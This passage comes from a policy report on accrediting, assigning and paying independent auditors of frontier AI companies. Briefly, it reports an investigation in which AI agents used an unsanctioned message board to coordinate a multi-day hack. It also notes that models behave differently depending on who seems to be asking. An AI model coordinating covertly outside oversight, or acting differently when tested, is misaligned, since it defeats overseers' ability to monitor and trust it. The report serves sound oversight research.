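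Information security matters more here than in most kinds of auditing, since Northgate will learn things that rival developers and foreign intelligence services would like to know. The authority should inspect Northgate's networks and devices, find out who owns it, and check how it keeps each client's material separate. The authority should also check for financial and personal ties to developers. The government grants security clearances to individuals, and only those who work on classified tests need one. Requiring clearances for the whole staff would needlessly exclude many foreign specialists.

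Northgate then takes a practical test, in which it has to find faults that the examiners have hidden. If it passes, the authority admits it to audit named areas for a fixed period, perhaps cyber alone for two years.

### What the three ISO standards require

Most admission schemes start from an international standard for the kind of organisation they are admitting. Three such standards could apply to AI auditors, but none covers how to test a language model.

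ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), requires a laboratory to act impartially, define the activities for which it claims competence, and document the skills each job needs. The laboratory must authorise particular people to develop methods, analyse results and approve reports. It must also check that its methods work and estimate the uncertainty of its measurements.

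These rules suit tests of what a model can do. Halden-4 completed 22 of 40 hacking tasks, or 55%. Suppose Halden's framework sets a limit of 50%. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample of the ones that matter, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.15

The model's true success rate could therefore be anywhere between about 40% and 70%, so Northgate can't be sure that it exceeds the limit. A "decision rule", as ISO/IEC 17025 uses the term, settles such cases by specifying how to allow for uncertainty when stating whether something conforms. A cautious rule would treat Halden-4 as over the limit unless the whole range fell below 50%. Northgate should choose its rule before it sees the score, because afterwards the client will prefer whichever rule gives the result it wants.

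The laboratory standard is less useful when the thing being tested reacts to the tester. Transluce found that models adapt their behavior to who seems to be asking, so a laboratory could get the same result every time and still be wrong about how a model behaves elsewhere.

ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies. ISO/IEC define inspection as examining an item and deciding whether it meets detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", general ones. This is closer to most of what an auditor of Halden would do. If Halden's framework calls for "adequate" monitoring of its AI agents, no instrument can measure adequacy, so somebody experienced has to look at the monitoring and decide.

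A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out in March 2026. It sorts inspection bodies by independence into two types instead of three: type A (the more independent) and type non-A. A network for frontier AI would presumably insist on type A. INAB, Ireland's accreditation board, lists other changes in *Transition requirements for inspections bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), including formal control of data and software and the validation of non-standard methods. Validation could be a lot of work for an AI auditor, since nearly all of its methods are non-standard. Existing inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. An AI programme that began now should use the new edition from the start to avoid reassessing every auditor before 2029.

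ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for bodies that certify products. The certifier evaluates a product, reviews the evidence, decides whether to certify it, and may keep it under surveillance afterwards. The certification must identify the product and the standard it meets, including the standard's date.

This is the worst fit of the three, because there is no product standard for a safe frontier model. A certificate for Halden-4 would suggest an agreed meaning of "safe" that doesn't exist, and Halden might change the model a week later. The habit of dating everything is still worth copying. An audit report should name the versions of the model and the framework, so that readers can tell when it is out of date. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2012 edition in 2024, but a revised text reached its final draft in 2026.

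| Standard | Written for | Best use in AI auditing | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measuring a model's abilities | Models may behave differently under test |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Judging safeguards, security and governance | Two competent inspectors may disagree |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Dated, version-specific findings and later checks | No agreed standard for a safe model |

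An auditor that wanted to do all of this work might need to meet the first two standards. NIST already uses the laboratory standard to admit testers of cryptographic modules, and FedRAMP uses the inspection standard for cloud assessors.

### How NVLAP accredits a laboratory

The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), a part of NIST separate from CAISI, accredits the cryptography laboratories. *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) explains that NVLAP considers a new field only when someone requests it. The request must show a need, estimate how many laboratories would apply, and state how much money and staff the requester will contribute. NVLAP consults the public before deciding, and if it approves the request, it develops the technical requirements with outside experts. Federal agencies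 may make such requests, so CAISI could probably start the process for AI evaluation without waiting for Congress.

If the programme existed, Northgate would pay a fee and submit its ownership details, an organisation chart, its management documents and the scope of accreditation it wanted. NVLAP would pick assessors whose knowledge matched that scope, and Northgate could object to one who had a conflict of interest. The assessors would read the documents, then visit, normally for one to five days, working from the same checklists they use at other laboratories.

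Northgate would have 30 days to explain the root cause of each fault the assessors found and either prove that it had fixed the fault or submit a plan to fix it. The chief of NVLAP makes the final decision, so the assessors who spent a week with the applicant don't have to refuse it themselves. The accreditation has an expiry date and lists the tests it covers. Assessors return during the first year and every two years after that.

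All this shows that a laboratory is well run, but NVLAP's programme for cryptography and security testing also requires applicants to prove that they can do the work. According to NIST (2022), the programme's technical experts first set an exam on the relevant standards and test methods, and a laboratory that fails doesn't get a visit. During the visit, assessors may quiz the staff and watch how they work together. They pay attention to how knowledge is spread across the team. This matters because a laboratory that depends on one skilled tester can lose its competence if that person leaves.

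The laboratory then receives what NIST calls a proficiency artifact, a product made with one or more deliberate violations of the standard. The laboratory must find and document the violations and identify which requirements they break. The artifact is confidential, and a laboratory that uses it for anything other than this test may put its accreditation at risk.

In an AI version, examiners could train a small model to behave well in English and badly in Welsh, or build a fake company with a safety framework and a year of invented emails. The fake company would take a lot of work, but it would assess governance auditors on skills that a written exam would barely test.

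Some of the programme's other rules would transfer. Besides the ban on testing modules it helped design, a laboratory must keep its testers physically and electronically separate from consultants and developers, and contract staff in key posts must pass the same exams. NIST also lets a company's own laboratory do the testing if it is organisationally independent within the company, a rule that would transfer badly. It may be tolerable when a government reviewer checks every report against a detailed standard, but a frontier AI network would have no such reviewer or standard.

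Accreditation means that a laboratory was competent when the assessors examined it. NIST's handbook states that accreditation "does not imply a guarantee of laboratory performance".

### How FedRAMP admits cloud assessors

FedRAMP is the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Private assessors do much of the checking, and they must pass two separate checks themselves before they are admitted. According to FedRAMP, an assessor is first accredited by A2LA, a private American accreditation body, and then approved by FedRAMP itself, after which it appears on a public list. In AI auditing terms, A2LA accredits and FedRAMP does something close to licensing.

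An applicant must first spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity inspection programme, working under ISO/IEC 17020, before FedRAMP will consider it. There is also a practical test, which A2LA says it arranges exclusively through a firm called BCR Cyber. A team has four hours with a simulated cloud system to read a shortened security plan, examine 20 security controls and interview people to find out which controls don't comply.

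FedRAMP (2026) issued consolidated rules in June that set out what assessors must do to stay in:

- They need a favourable A2LA check every year and a full reassessment at least every two years. If A2LA finds a problem, they have 75 days to correct it.
- They must complete at least two assessments every two years, so a firm can't collect the title and never practise.
- They must report any foreign interest, influence or control annually, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours.
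- They may not assess a cloud service within two years of advising on it, unless FedRAMP grants a published exception.

Work by staff who lack the required qualifications doesn't count. This prevents a firm from being admitted on the strength of its best people and then sending cheaper, unqualified staff to do the work.

The minimum workload for AI auditors would need some thought. An IVO with one client would write at least four reports in two years, easily satisfying a rule like FedRAMP's. But if only eight developers each had to hire an IVO, at most eight IVOs could have a main client at any time. A competent ninth would lose its place for lack of customers, even though the network might badly need a spare.

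The year-long wait is a bigger problem. In cloud security it shows that a firm can keep up its standards, but several generations of frontier AI models come out in a year, and a small nonprofit might run out of money before any of its work counted. A network could keep the practical test and let a good result replace most of the wait.

Assessors in the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification programme must meet the same inspection standard as FedRAMP's, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) from ANAB, another American accreditation body. That programme also raises the concern that few assessors may qualify.

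### A practical test with 20 planted faults

NIST's artifacts and FedRAMP's exercise both test applicants by hiding faults and counting how many they find. For AI, the examiners could build a mock developer with 20 hidden faults. For example, the safety report might describe an older version of the model than the one on sale, the monitoring system might skip every conversation in Portuguese, or a manager might have approved the release a day before the test results arrived. Northgate would have to find at least 16 of the faults to pass.

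Suppose Northgate finds each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of passing is a binomial sum:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k = 16 to 20

Here *k* is the number of faults found and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* they are. There are 4,845 ways to find exactly 16, for instance. A strong auditor with *p* = 0.9 gets

0.090 + 0.190 + 0.285 + 0.270 + 0.122 ≈ 0.96

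and a weak one with *p* = 0.6 gets

0.0350 + 0.0123 + 0.0031 + 0.0005 + 0.00004 ≈ 0.05

The strong auditor passes about 96% of the time and the weak one about 5%, which is a good result for such a short test. The test is less reliable for auditors in between. One who finds 80% of faults passes 63% of the time, and one who finds 70% passes 24% of the time, so luck plays a large part in which of them are admitted. Allowing three attempts at fresh versions of the test would raise the weak auditor's chance of passing at least once to about 15%.

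These numbers depend on the faults being independent, realistic and secret, and each of those can fail.

If several faults need the same skill, an auditor will tend to find all of them or none. Suppose the 20 faults come in five groups of four, and an auditor either spots a whole group or misses it. The faults then provide only five independent tests, though the examiners may not realize this. To pass, an auditor must spot at least four of the five groups. The strong auditor still passes 92% of the time, but the weak one passes 34% of the time.

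Unrealistic faults are a bigger problem. People who plant faults tend to plant the kind they know how to describe, like a missing signature or a switched-off filter. An auditor who finds 95% of these planted faults but only half of the faults in real companies would pass more than 99% of the time, even though the test is meant to exclude such auditors. Past incidents are probably the best source of realistic faults. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases in which testing went wrong, and examiners could disguise and reuse them.

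Details of the faults could leak, because applicants talk to each other and staff change jobs. If the weak auditor learns half the faults in advance, it needs to find only six of the other ten, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 63%. The authority should replace some faults in every round and compare scores on the old and new ones. An applicant that finds nearly all the old faults but only half the new ones probably learned about the old ones in advance.

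The test also has to count false alarms, because an auditor who calls everything a fault will find all 20. The mock company therefore needs plenty of sound practices that look suspicious, with a penalty for calling them faults. Some faults also matter more than others, and an auditor could catch 16 clerical errors but miss the four critical faults that let the model escape. It would be better for the authority to require applicants to find three of those four than all of them, because even the strong auditor would find all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The authority should also ask applicants who fail to explain what they missed.

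### Britain's decision to start with people

In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for AI assurance, its term for ways to measure and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy. The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, such as a bias audit, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to work towards certifying professionals first.

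The roadmap argued against accrediting firms because their services differ so much that requirements to fit them all would be hard to write, and because the standards accredited firms could use were still few and narrow. It also saw drawbacks in certifying processes. Firms often combine several processes to suit a client, and a certificate for one of them would be slow to change as practice improved. Certification might also imply a consensus about methods "where it does not exist".

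Professional certification looked more promising because it would help firms show that their staff were competent, and there was some demand for it. BCS, the British professional body for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, though it also sells professional certification and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The government thought auditing might be the best place to begin because it was more mature than other kinds of assurance.

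An exam for auditors needs agreed content just as much as an accreditation scheme does. The government largely acknowledged this in its roadmap, which said that creating a regulated profession immediately might be premature. A new consortium would first write a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need, and certification would come later.

For frontier AI, certifying individuals would also leave out much of what matters about a firm. Even if every member of Northgate's team holds an excellent certificate, Halden still doesn't know whether Northgate's network is secure, whether its records are complete, or whether its directors will back an employee who writes an unwelcome report. One clear advantage of certifying individuals is that three good auditors who leave a big consultancy can take their credentials with them and start a competitor.

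The British market is also much broader than frontier AI. The roadmap counted more than 524 companies, employing about 12,500 people, and much of their work concerns ordinary uses of AI. It may be easier to write requirements for a handful of frontier auditors who do similar work than for hundreds of firms with different specialities.

The consortium has since formed, with BCS leading the work on professional standards and the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute supporting the work on measurement and innovation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. techUK, a trade body, leads the industry advisory group. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods aimed at highly capable AI, with the first round of applications due in spring 2026. This funding addresses the lack of good methods more directly than certification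 can.

Meanwhile, UKAS is developing a way to accredit the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate would show Halden's customers that the company has orderly procedures for handling AI risks, but not whether Halden-4 can break into a bank's computer systems.

### Accredit now or wait

The British worry about false consensus is the best reason to wait. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5, it ran out of software tasks that were hard enough. If an authority had accredited auditors a year earlier on condition that they used those tasks, they would have had to keep using a test that could no longer measure the strongest models. Developers would have gone on releasing models while someone proposed a replacement, consulted on it and approved it.

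Cost is the other reason. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, which found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the expense. Large firms can afford this more easily. If admission cost $400,000 in fees and staff time, it would take a fifth of a research group's $2 million budget, but only 0.04% of the revenue of a $1 billion consultancy. The consultancy would probably also have better manuals and neater records, which are easy to inspect, while the research group might have better tests. An admission process that gave most of its marks for paperwork could therefore exclude the people who know the most about AI.

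But waiting also has drawbacks, and they are already starting to appear. The Accord's companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December without any test of who qualifies, and Illinois requires annual audits by firms that apparently need no licence. Firms that win this early work will gain experience, contacts and influence over what counts as normal practice. By the time an authority starts vetting auditors, these firms may be large enough to shape the rules, so delay doesn't protect small newcomers as reliably as its supporters hope.

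Meanwhile, buyers have little information for judging auditors. The UK government found that no certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, and that their quality was hard to judge. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That would happen if, for example, a company could defend itself by pointing to a worthless audit.

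The choice is easier if the authority accredits auditors for their abilities and lets them choose their methods. It could admit Northgate for cyber audits because Northgate found the planted faults, then let Northgate change its tests at any time, as long as it validated each new test and told the authority. The first admissions could last a year, and fees could rise with the applicant's size. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and a short practical test seems to suit that goal better than a long review of documents.

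Some areas are ready for this kind of testing sooner than others. Examiners can already build a realistic computer network with a way to steal a model's weights, and they will know for certain whether an applicant found it. Testing auditors on loss of control is much harder, because even the examiners may not know the right answer. For now, an authority could admit auditors for cyber and weight security, and publish the methods and test results of those who work on loss of control without declaring any of them qualified.

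## Choosing and paying the auditor for each company

A competent auditor can still have reasons to go easy on a client. Even if Northgate passes every admission test, someone has to decide whether it audits Halden or another developer, who pays, and whether Northgate loses its next contract if it writes a harsh report. Under today's voluntary contracts, the company being audited has most of the say in these decisions.

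### Fees, switching and consulting work

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both forbid fees that depend on the auditor's findings. But a company can still decline to renew its auditor's contract after a harsh report. It could also ask several firms for a preliminary opinion and hire the one whose opinion it liked best.

The problem is worse when the auditor also sells the client other services. If Northgate earned $2 million from auditing Halden and $30 million from advising it, the partner in charge of the advice would have a reason to push for a favorable audit.

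Accenture has a conflict of this kind with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also helps other businesses and governments deploy AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of its own customers. Anthropic said that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the evaluation. Using a separate unit may reduce the conflict a little, but Accenture still owns Faculty.

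On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that work on AI evaluation, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators who work inside AI companies not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. That condition also suits the Forum's members, which probably have much less to sell besides research and evaluation, but it is still sensible.

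### Jobs, rivals and shared funders

An evaluator who hopes to work at Halden has a reason to please the company, and one who has just left may still own shares in it, have friends there or resent it. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this question misses people who recently left the company, recently finished consulting for it, or are discussing a job with it.

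Bak-Coleman notes that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR in October was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR deserves some credit, because his source appears to be METR's own disclosures. In another of his examples, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. An easy fix is to ask about past interests too, as scientific journals do. PNAS, for instance, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

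An auditor's ties to a rival can bias its report against the company being audited. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, but the standard has a gap because it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and this gap isn't evidence of a biased assessment. American heart specialists have a useful rule for such cases, which lets an expert with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion of a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

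Money can also reach evaluators indirectly. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced connections among AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. He found that some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if oil companies had the same ties to the groups that inspected them.

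A donor whose fortune depends on Anthropic's share price could prefer a lenient report. But a charity's donor has less control over a particular report than a client who can cancel a contract, and evidence of connections doesn't show that anyone used them. Bak-Coleman is concerned with actual influence and also with whether the public can trust the structure. He quotes a good test from METR's own policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. METR applies this test to itself, which is a weakness. In a government network, the authority that admits auditors could apply it instead.

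Shared beliefs can bias auditors even when payment does not. If most auditors think loss of control is the greatest danger, they will probably look for it carefully and give less attention to other risks, such as fraud. Hiring a second auditor with the same beliefs would not help much.

### The dispute over METR's ties

These concerns became public in September 2026, when critics attacked METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days.

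Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. They also pointed out that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, the former CAISI specialist, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

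METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR published on 26 August and news of the appointment came about two weeks later, which is consistent with that order of events. The reply doesn't establish when OpenAI and Christiano first discussed the position, which a careful conflict-of-interest rule would also cover. Curi reported no evidence that the marriage affected the findings.

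The report is some evidence against the charge that the investigators were soft on OpenAI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's own account disappointed him because it mostly confirmed what people already knew. He found METR's account far more alarming. Mowshowitz has long worried about AI risk, so he isn't a neutral judge, but an investigator who wanted to protect OpenAI would be unlikely to publish something so much more damaging than the company did.

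The critics also worry about opposite biases. Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators with industry ties will be too lenient, while people who object to effective altruism often think its members exaggerate the dangers of AI. The same background could therefore make an auditor seem too lenient to one critic and too harsh to another. No conflict-of-interest rule can satisfy both, but full disclosure lets readers judge for themselves.

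AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of frontier companies are well suited to evaluate models. The companies have an interest in making this argument, but it is largely right. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its developers might have cut corners, and there are few places to learn this outside the frontier companies. Excluding everyone who has worked at one of these companies, or has a friend or spouse there, might leave a network with almost no qualified auditors. One former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack as an alternative, which suggests that the list of qualified outsiders is short.

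### Free access and pressure from the state

METR refuses fees but still depends on AI companies for access. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models, used in the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic also supplied free tokens for METR's October assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

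Tokens give a company little influence over METR, which can't use them to pay salaries. The hope of being invited back is probably a stronger influence. If Halden stopped giving Northgate early access to its models, Northgate would lose the material it built its reputation on, even if Halden had never paid it. Bak-Coleman includes future access among the conflicts that AEF-1 doesn't address.

According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the EU's code of practice asks developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access for testing. This makes evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it solves only part of the problem. Developers can still choose which evaluators get access, so an evaluator that criticises a developer risks losing it.

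Political pressure differs from the other conflicts because it comes from the state. If Northgate feared that a hostile official would revoke its licence, it might exaggerate a fault in Halden's safeguards, or overlook the same fault at a company the official favoured. The White House's treatment of CAISI makes this a realistic concern. It also complicates the obvious solution to the other conflicts, because taking the choice of auditor away from companies usually means giving it to the government.

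### When leniency pays

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to weigh the risk of losing a client against the risk of losing its licence. The same trade-off applies to any auditor who cares only about money. Such an auditor will go easy on a client when

d × F > q × P

Here *d* is the extra chance that the auditor loses the client if it writes an honest, harsh report instead of a soft one, and *F* is the value of the future fees it would lose. The chance that a supervisor detects a soft report is *q*, and *P* is what the auditor would then lose in fines and future work.

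Suppose an honest report would raise the chance that Halden drops Northgate by 30 percentage points, and Northgate would then lose $10 million in future fees. The honest report has an expected cost to Northgate of $3 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being detected and the penalty is $20 million, its expected cost is only $1 million.

Under random assignment, a public body picks the auditor by lot. If the last report has no effect on the next draw, an honest report doesn't reduce the auditor's chance of being hired again, so *d* is zero and the auditor loses no money by being honest. Better supervision raises the expected penalty for a dishonest report, which is $4 million if the chance of detection is 0.2.

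| Chance of detection | Halden chooses its auditor | A public body draws the auditor by lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leniency pays, by $2 million | Honesty pays, by $1 million |
| 0.2 | Honesty pays, by $1 million | Honesty pays, by $4 million |

Either reform alone is enough with these invented numbers, but both are easier to weaken than they look in the table. To catch a lenient auditor, a supervisor must check the right report, spot the problem and be willing to act. Suppose it repeats 20% of Northgate's tests, and a repeat exposes a softened result 60% of the time. The chance of detection is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the expected penalty is $2.4 million, so leniency is again profitable for Northgate if Halden chooses its auditor. A supervisor might also hesitate to strike off one of only five qualified firms, which would reduce the chance further.

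Consulting work can completely cancel the benefit of assigning auditors at random. If Northgate also expects to sell Halden $40 million of advice over the coming years, and a harsh audit adds 0.3 to the chance of losing that work, an honest audit costs Northgate an expected $12 million, even when Halden has no say over the audit. The chance of detection would have to exceed 0.6 to offset that loss. A network that assigns auditors must still strictly limit what else they can sell to the companies they audit.

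### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when a market has a few very large clients. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies to rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. A small number of investment banks arranged much of this business, so an agency that displeased one of them could lose a lot of deals.

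Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, mention two studies that help show the conflict. Griffin and Tang found that one credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as expected from the inequality when *F* is large.

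Officials mostly tried partial remedies. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront, which made it harder for issuers to shop around and pay only for a favourable one. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and the board was never created. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives, so they had arranged to test one.

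### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The rules required audit teams to have four members with relevant degrees and to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm whose reports were inaccurate.

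Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably making up measurements.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and placed 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four parts:

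1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

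Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of readings for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings did. Auditors seemed to prefer numbers just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean plant might attract attention. About 73% of their particulate readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

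The new system reduced these false reports of compliance by about 80%. The improvement is unlikely to be due to better auditors choosing to join, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. But some cheating continued under the new system, where 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

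Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

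The result for auditors is more robust than the result for plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system accounted for much of the difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argued that the parts depend on each other, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and repeat checks are a weak deterrent if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient.

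### How far Gujarat's results apply to frontier AI

As in Gujarat, auditors of frontier AI would probably report more honestly if they didn't need to please the companies they audit, but the effect would almost certainly be smaller. Gujarat's auditors were filing invented numbers and charging less than real measurements would have cost, while METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gave it access. There is less outright fabrication to remove in AI auditing, and any leniency is likely to be in which questions auditors choose and how they word their conclusions.

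The market for frontier AI audits is also far smaller. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served the plants, and more auditors wanted to join than the researchers needed. If a frontier AI network had eight developers and five accredited auditors, and assigned auditors by lot every year, Northgate would have a one-in-five chance of auditing Halden in any given year and a 67% chance of auditing it at least once in five years (1 − 0.8⁵). Halden couldn't influence the draw, but Northgate would know that they were likely to meet again, and that Halden could retaliate for an unpleasant audit by answering Northgate's emails slowly.

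Some subjects may have only one eligible auditor, so assignment can't be random. If three firms can test for loss of control and two have ties to Halden, the third must audit Halden. Halden can then predict its auditor years ahead, and the authority can't easily remove that auditor for poor work.

Frequent changes would also be wasteful. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. Auditors spend much of such a period learning how the company works, and a yearly draw would make a new team start again each time. It would also give Halden's secrets to more firms. A single, non-renewable term of perhaps three years would keep most of the benefit of changing auditors. Northgate would have time to understand Halden and could not gain a fourth year by writing a lenient report.

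Repeat measurements would check some AI audit findings better than others. An engineering college could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe ten days later, and a second laboratory could rerun Northgate's 40 hacking tasks on the same version of Halden-4. But if Northgate concluded that Halden's monitoring was adequate, a second auditor who disagreed might be better, worse or just more cautious. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky for such judgements, because they would earn more by guessing what the second auditor would say than by thinking for themselves, and could be rewarded for missing the same problem as everyone else.

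Plants in Gujarat also had a reason to act on honest reports, since the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. American frontier developers face no comparable penalty under the voluntary arrangements. With random assignment, the public could get a more honest account of Halden's safeguards, but Halden might not improve them unless someone could punish it for not doing so.

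### The proposed clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, September 2026) makes the most direct American proposal for separating developers from their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. It would also oversee the auditing firms, and its funding would help new ones enter the market.

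For example, Halden might pay the clearinghouse a yearly fee and request an audit of Halden-4. The clearinghouse would look for accredited firms with the right skills and no serious ties to Halden, assign Northgate, and pay it from the pool. Halden would still pay for the audit, but Northgate would depend on the clearinghouse for its next job. This arrangement resembles the one in Gujarat, where auditors were also assigned and paid centrally.

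Unlike the plants in Gujarat, developers could leave the clearinghouse if it is voluntary. Careful developers may join while careless ones stay away, and a member that disliked its auditor could stop paying. If eight developers contributed equally and two left, the clearinghouse would lose a quarter of its income. Its managers might then start to assign more lenient auditors, which would move the old conflict of interest from the auditor to the clearinghouse.

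Congress could prevent this by requiring large developers to pay the fee. To keep the scheme voluntary, it could instead require members to commit for several years or offer them a benefit for joining. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a voluntary scheme, in which companies join to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A legal benefit would probably attract members, but it would also make a worthless audit more harmful.

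Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so that agencies can no longer be relied on to do neutral technical oversight by themselves. They propose that private auditors do the checking under federal oversight. This makes it harder for an official to rewrite a finding, but the clearinghouse would still be a federal body, so an administration could reward a friendly developer with a lenient auditor and send the toughest one to a company it disliked. A public lottery among all qualified firms without conflicts of interest would leave officials much less room to do that than a private decision about which firm was the best match.

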